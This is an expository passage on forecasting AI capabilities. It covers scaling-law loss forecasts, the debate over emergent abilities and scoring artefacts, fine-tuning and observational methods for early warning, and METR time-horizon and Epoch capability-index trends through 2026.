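Chinchilla tested a recommendation about how to allocate compute, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of the loss forecast itself. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses with a power law in compute plus a constant floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

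Forecasting GPT-4's loss was a much stronger test than fitting a curve to existing models, because the forecast could have failed. But conditions were favourable, since OpenAI controlled the training method at every size and had designed it to behave predictably as models grew. The company did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, and it showed the forecast's accuracy on a graph without stating the error numerically. Outsiders would have found it much harder to make the forecast, because the small models used for it were also private.

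The constant floor in OpenAI's curve matters for predicting loss at higher compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published laws and finds that nearly all studies without a floor report loss proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. With a floor, the part of the loss above it falls much faster, with an exponent of about −0.15 for the original Chinchilla constants and −0.18 for the corrected ones. Both kinds of curve can fit the same small models well but predict different losses as compute grows. If a developer increases compute tenfold for a model with a loss of 1.97, the curve without a floor predicts 1.76, which is below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate no amount of training can beat. The curve with the floor predicts about 1.92.

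### How fragile the fits are

The dispute over Kaplan's exponent was not an isolated case. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 came with their analysis code, and 23 did not describe how they fitted their curves. Most of the papers used models with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely be extrapolated.

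Li and colleagues also refitted the laws while changing one choice at a time. When they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio at large scale was below 18. When they kept only models with at least 22, it was above 22. A researcher who trains only models near the ratio they expect to be best may therefore get that ratio back from the fit. Dropping the largest models or using one learning rate for all sizes also changed the estimate considerably.

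More careful experiments can fix part of this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University fitted laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, a range that other researchers had considered too small to be reliable. This worked because they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 they found one, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

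Lourie and colleagues also found that six ways of counting parameters each gave a reasonable law. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song's explanation, because Lourie's team judged how well the laws predicted loss, whereas the Kaplan dispute was about how to divide compute between model size and data. A law can predict loss well and still give a poor division of compute.

Long extrapolations remained unreliable even after tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. At large scales the prediction depends mostly on E, the loss that the curve approaches, and small models' losses give little information about E because they are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues advise against choosing between two designs by comparing their extrapolated losses alone. OpenAI's successful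 forecast across a factor of 10,000 in compute does not show that anyone with a few small models can do the same.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The laws described so far cover pretraining. The same formula doesn't fit reinforcement learning or the compute that models use when they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has no fixed text to predict, so researchers have to fit a curve to some other score.

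Li and colleagues' survey includes reinforcement-learning studies that fitted scaling laws to scores from a reward model, which rates answers, or to Elo ratings, the measure of relative playing strength used in chess. In one study of Elo ratings, the researchers could not get a power law when they used test loss instead. Each law is specific to its score and task, and the constants in one law are of little use for predicting those in another.

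Many important scores also have a maximum, such as 100% of the problems in a test, so they cannot keep following a power law. An S-shaped curve is often a better choice. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of several thousand models after post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. S-shaped curves described these upper limits well. On four benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also fit models released in the following months. On difficult mathematics, the limit kept rising, so a forecast from the older models would have been too low.

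Zhang and colleagues measured pretraining compute but not the compute that developers spent on reinforcement learning, so their results don't provide a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They do show that such a law is most needed for mathematics and instruction following, where pretrained models scored far below the upper limit and much of the final score depended on post-training. On tests of knowledge, pretrained models were already close to the limit.

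Compute at answering time has some simple mathematics of its own. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The chance of failure on one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is faster than any power law. The average failure rate across a whole test falls more slowly, because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones remain. The shape of that curve depends on the mix of problems, so a forecaster cannot apply it to a different test without knowing that mix. This calculation does not apply when a model spends its compute on one long chain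 of reasoning or has no way to check its answers.

So far, no formula for reinforcement learning or longer answers has as good a track record as the pretraining laws. Safety teams can't wait for a better formula before they account for the compute used in both. Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit of AISI's 32-step attack, so a forecast that assumed a smaller limit would have understated what an attacker with more money could do.

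### What a safety team can learn from a loss forecast

A loss forecast helps a team check a training run. If the loss departs from the forecast, something about the data or training differs from the small runs, and other forecasts based on those runs become doubtful too. The team can also use the formula to estimate how much compute a competitor would need to reach the same loss, or how much compute a better split between model size and data would save.

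Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. A team could then learn about a planned model by testing an existing one trained on the same data to the same loss. This does not work if the training data change or if no existing model has reached that loss, which is usually the case for the most advanced models.

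Loss is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and scored them for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher at predicting text, but the text it generated was about as toxic. A safety team could not have learned this from even a perfect forecast of Chinchilla's loss.

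Even for predicting abilities, average loss leaves out some useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict accuracy on 66 tasks later in a training run. A standard method that converts average loss into accuracy was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, even though it was given the true future loss. A neural network trained to predict from the model's early accuracies and its losses on individual tokens was off by 2.0 points. A version given only average losses did worse than this network.

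A rare ability can have almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose one in a million test tokens depends on knowing how to write a certain kind of exploit, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to each of them from 1% to 99%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by ln(99), or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000046. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error on E alone is 0.03, several thousand times larger. To get warning of such an ability, a team has to look directly for signs of it in smaller models.

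## From loss to abilities, and the problem of emergence

Developers can often predict a model's loss before they train it, but users and attackers care about downstream tasks, such as passing an exam or breaking into a network. While the loss falls smoothly, the score on such a task can stay at zero, jump or get worse.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of jumps in performance and called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating smaller models' scores. As compute increases, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to a threshold and then rises well above chance.

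Many of the cases involve few-shot prompting, in which a model's input contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion.

Another case shows how a flat score can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later scored above chance without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

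Wei and colleagues thought that the size at which models gain an ability can change. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though both were more than twice its size. Better training data may be the reason. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it to work with 11 billion. A regulation that exempts models below a certain size could therefore become outdated even if no one trains a bigger model.

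### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

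| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A test that gives credit only for perfect answers turns a modest improvement per token into a steep rise in the score. Small tests make the rise look even more abrupt. When p is 0.50, a model gets all ten tokens right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

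Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they rescored the same answers by the number of token corrections needed, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified appeared under one of two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. They also created a jump in a simple image network by counting a picture as correctly reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff.

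Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the task scores stayed flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring can cause jumps too. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 34% while its most probable wrong option stays at 35%, its score doesn't change, but a further rise to 36% would earn full credit.

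Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergent abilities. The paper is more cautious, concluding only that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts and accepting that language models may have real ones.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that many real outcomes are all-or-nothing, which makes the careful version easier to defend. Consider a cyberattack with 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulated network. If a model completes each step with probability 0.90, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 0.99, 72%. The company under attack faces this sharp rise whatever metric researchers use, but testers can warn it earlier by measuring success on each step.

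Converting per-step forecasts back into a forecast for the whole attack magnifies any error. A forecaster who expects a 95% success rate per step when the true rate is 97% will predict 19% overall instead of 38%. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and one step the model can never complete reduces the chance of success to zero.

### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

Some jumps remain under a different metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. They gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss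 fell to about 2.2, then started to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

For the two exam tests, Du and colleagues also tried continuous scores. The probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, did improve before the threshold. But a model that gives 25% to each of four options, whatever the question, gets a Brier score of

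(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

and the models did no better than this until they passed the threshold. Their early improvement came from making less confident guesses, not from knowing more answers. This weakens one of Schaeffer's results, the finding that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear under the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may have been of the same kind.

A model's exam score can jump without a sudden gain in knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) cites evidence that scores on MMLU jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. A smaller model might know some of the answers but fail to pick the right letter. A safety tester who relies on multiple-choice questions could therefore underestimate what a model knows about dangerous chemicals, for example.

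Zhao and colleagues also found a source of jumps that neither side of the debate had emphasised. A number called the seed fixes a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. Researchers who plot scores against size usually train only one model at each size. Zhao's team trained 200 small transformers with different seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing.

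As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher following a single seed across sizes could see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed. Runs still split into successes and failures when the team used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Successful runs appeared only once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This was a real threshold, but it came at a smaller size than the switch in the most common result, so a model of a given size may be able to learn something that most models of that size don't.

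The evidence for larger models is thinner. To imitate independent runs with less compute, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset two of its last components to random values and trained it again, 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A score near zero means that a copy failed to produce valid answers, so the experiment mostly measures whether copies learned the answer format. All the copies also shared the same original pretraining, and no developer will train a leading model 80 times to measure how much the results vary.

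The result still matters for forecasting, because the training losses of these copies formed a single group and did not reveal the split in their MMLU scores. Near a threshold, a forecaster might do better to estimate the probability that a run will learn the ability than to give one expected score.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises steadily on a finer one. For safety work, this question matters less than whether anyone was recording the finer score before the jump.

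### How often task scores follow a predictable curve

Emergence would be a small problem if it were rare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how common it and other irregularities are, using results from an earlier project that had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a curve such as

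y = a e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. They sorted the curves into six types:

| Type of curve | What happens as models get better at predicting text |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score follows the fitted curve |
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
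| Noisy | The score improves, but with large scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises in an S-shape |

The choice of held-out text can also reverse a conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting the same task scores against loss on C4 and against loss on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when plotted against C4 loss, but the C4 models looked better when plotted against code loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve against C4 loss, but the C4 models looked far better against code loss. Models that have learned more about code have a lower loss on code, which moves their points along the horizontal axis even if they are no better at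 the task.

The details of a test also affect whether its results follow a trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, which used different prompts and sometimes a different number of answer options. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one project and changed direction in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but only because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. The researchers had to exclude one more task because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct.

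The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and a different set would give a different number. The BoolQ case suggests that some irregular curves would look regular over a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better measurement might solve much of the problem. Until it does, forecasters have to check each task separately, and each check requires models large enough to show a trend.

This is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, because two quantities can be tightly related without the relation having a simple shape. In Du and colleagues' experiment, all models with a loss of 2.3 scored about 25% on MMLU, and models with a loss of 2.0 had higher scores that were also about equal. Someone who saw only the models with a loss of 2.3 or more could not have known that scores would start to rise at 2.2. In their 2026 work on small-scale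 experiments, Lourie and colleagues also accept that equal loss goes with equal ability, even when nobody can predict the ability.

More flexible methods have improved on the simple curves. In 2026, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict task accuracy, using data from 144 training runs of smaller models. The ranges it gave as 80% likely to contain the result did so 78% of the time, and it picked the better of two training configurations in 77% of comparisons. Its advantage over the simpler formulas was largest on unfamiliar families of models, where the formulas had about four times their usual error.

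However, the network needs accuracy scores from the first 20% of a run. For a leading model, the warning would come before release but after the developer had committed a great deal of money. If a score stays at zero during that period, the network must predict from the losses on individual tokens alone.

### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is a decline in a score as models grow. The best-known example comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat these falsehoods. This makes sense if the falsehoods are common in the training text, because a model that predicts the text better will also predict the falsehoods in it better. However, the test's creators picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which may have exaggerated the trend.

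DeepMind later ran its Gopher models on a multiple-choice version of the test. The smaller models did no better than chance, but the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. A forecaster who extended the GPT-3 trend would have expected the larger models to do worse. The two results come from different families of models and different versions of the test, so they don't form a single U-shaped curve.

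On a simple counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which average accuracy fell as models grew. They attribute the fall to a shift in the mix of successful and failed runs. For example, if failed runs score zero, and the share of successful runs falls from 60% to 40% while their average accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 42% to 32%. The successful runs in the experiment also kept improving in those ranges. A developer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that larger models were worse at the task.

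Some unwanted behaviour also increases with model size. According to Wei and colleagues, larger models are more likely to repeat passages memorised from their training data, and on one test they gave more biased answers to ambiguous questions. Better training can reduce both problems, but a lower loss does not by itself remove either.

### Bringing emergence forward by fine-tuning

An early-warning method has to work while every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes provides such a warning. Models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that were only prompted, and with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models beat chance.

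They described the score after fine-tuning by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the chance score, and A is how fast the score rises after it takes off. E is the loss at which it takes off. They then fitted the way E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k (log D)^α + C

with fitted constants k, α and C. To predict when a model will manage the task with prompting alone, they reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off E.

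They tested this on four benchmarks with the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the formula using 3-billion-parameter versions saved at different stages of training, then compared its forecast with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the stronger saved versions to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU it would have worked using models with about a quarter of the compute (a factor of 4.3), and on school mathematics problems the factor was 3.9. On the other two tasks it was only 2.3 and 1.9. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on some coding problems across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but smaller models had already begun to solve those problems.

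The method is also less precise than it seems from an error of 0.1. Snell and colleagues used it to forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that progress would start at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require a model with about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the predicted size by roughly a factor of three. They could not check the forecast. They also compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and kept the one that generally did best, so it may be less accurate on a new task.

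Nobody knows why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up an internal change that larger models go through anyway, or it may only make an existing ability easier to use. Circuit research on sudden learning might show which. If fine-tuning only makes existing abilities easier to use, the method can't forecast abilities that no current model has. Snell and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

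The fine-tuning examples for a dangerous ability may themselves be hazardous. A team would need, for instance, hundreds of working attacks, and would end up with a model trained to carry them out. The experiment would still be worth doing in some cases, because attackers can fine-tune any model with downloadable weights. Such a model is already dangerous once fine-tuning can produce the ability.

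### Inferring skills from many public models

A cheaper approach uses models that other people have already trained. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws of this kind in 2024. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying skill factors can summarise a long list of scores. In simplified form, with a single factor S, the method has two steps:

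S = u log C + v

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wS + z)))

C is training compute. The constants u and v differ between families of models, because some developers get more skill out of the same compute. The constants w and z describe the task and are the same for every family. A forecaster can therefore pool data from families trained in very different ways and get far more data points than any one developer has.

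Zhang and colleagues similarly used thousands of public models to estimate the best scores attainable at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, they put the limit at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Among models without post-training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less, but the upper limit after post-training rose much more consistently. They checked their curves against newer models only within the range of compute that the older models had covered. The curves held on four of six benchmarks, which shows that the relation lasted, but not that it extends to larger models.

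Skill factors help most when the task draws on the same skills as the benchmarks and some models have begun to succeed at it. If every model fails, the data limit where the S-shaped curve can start to rise but don't show where it does. Suppose the best current model fails 500 times out of 500. Its true success rate could be 0.6% or 0.006%. If the odds of success rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, a model with 100 times the compute would succeed 38% of the time in the first case, which would justify emergency preparations, and 0.6% of the time in the second, which would justify none.

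Making more attempts and scoring partial progress both narrow this range. Fine-tuning can produce successes where prompting doesn't, which allows a rough estimate of the threshold. In results so far, this has given warning of abilities that would appear with two to four times as much compute, but only abilities that researchers already know how to test and teach. None of these methods gives warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

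## Trend lines for dangerous capabilities

People preparing for a dangerous capability need to know when it will arrive, but scaling curves for individual tasks give only a loss or an amount of compute. To estimate dates, policymakers and forecasters mostly plot the capability of each leading model against its release date and extend the line. The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

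A trend over time has weaker support than a scaling law. A developer can choose a model's size and test what a larger one does, but a model's release date doesn't cause its capabilities. The trend line reflects the combined effect of growth in spending, better algorithms and new training methods at several companies. Nobody can vary all of these in a small experiment to check whether the trend still holds.

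### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals work on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then gives a model suitable tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.

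Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic axis. It relates the chance of success p to the human time t, and one way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are simply h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

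METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be a quarter of the 50% horizon if β were 1. The two are not independent, because both come from a two-parameter curve that can't fit its top and bottom separately. METR (2026) notes that better performance on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% estimate. This makes the curve less useful for safety work, because an attacker who can retry cares about tasks on which the model rarely succeeds. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts would mainly help with that last group.

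A model's "time horizon" is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

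Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every recorded time were double the true one, every horizon would also be double its true value, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested source of bias is that METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

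### Capability indices

A time horizon depends on one set of tasks. A composite index combines many benchmarks, so it can compare models that took different tests and can continue when an old test becomes too easy. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and relates them by

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is a constant for each benchmark that sets how quickly its scores rise. With s = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 73% on one of difficulty 140. A program finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce a large table of scores. Nobody has to time a human, because the difficulty of a benchmark comes from how well the various models do on it. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version with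 better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

The numbers have no natural unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving s. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. One more point could be a small improvement at one place on the scale and a huge one at another. In that case, the shape of the graph alone would not establish whether progress was steady or had sped up.

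Time horizons have the same problem even though they are measured in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain why their horizons have grown faster since then.

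Epoch AI also found a recent acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data for a firm conclusion. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

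### How the predictions turned out

In METR's first graph, published in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not use a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowing, and without slowing, small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. Progress that year had been faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump those arguments allowed for.

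In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, increasing their number from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only 5 of those 31. The long-run doubling time did not change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but the recent trend became faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
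|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models were the same in both calculations, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster extending the trend therefore has to choose which tasks it should cover, as well as which years.

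That same month, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by that date. Recent progress seemed faster than the trend, so Cotra gave a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

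In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the January forecast in March, less than two months after making it, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and relied more on the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra also argued that projects of several weeks are easier to divide into parts than a one-day job, so a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on much longer ones by working in teams. But dividing a large project well is difficult, and Cotra doubted that the approach would fully work.

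METR's 95% interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50% ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed too few of the long tasks, and METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the revised tasks as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

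Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single 160-hour attempt would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month.

A forecaster in February thus had an uncertain starting point and an uncertain rate. If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

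Ten months of growth gives these values:

| Horizon in February | After ten months, doubling every 7 months | After ten months, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 14 hours | 36 hours |
| 12 hours | 32 hours | 82 hours |
| 66 hours | 178 hours | 453 hours |

The rate alone changes the central forecast from 32 to 82 hours, and it matters even more over a longer period. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings, or 26 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. A twofold error in the starting point moves the date by only one doubling time.

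*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gave a reason to expect the slower rate to return. It attributed the recent growth, about tenfold a year, partly to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It argued that growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so fast.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The slowdown had not arrived, though it could still come in 2027. A 40-hour working week is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's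 January forecast and well short of the March guess of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had again changed the tasks, and most of their human times are estimates. Forty hours is also within the interval METR gave Opus 4.6 in February.

### Horizons on real work

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to establish a separate trend.

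Other evidence supports this. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models some of the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. One explanation is that companies train for the kind of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range that mattered most for an earlier generation of models contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs. Developers were already working on both for commercial reasons.

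The author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI with the METR horizons implied by the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the internal horizons were only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also found that the gap had grown since June, and concluded that forecasts based on METR's graph badly overstate what AI can do.

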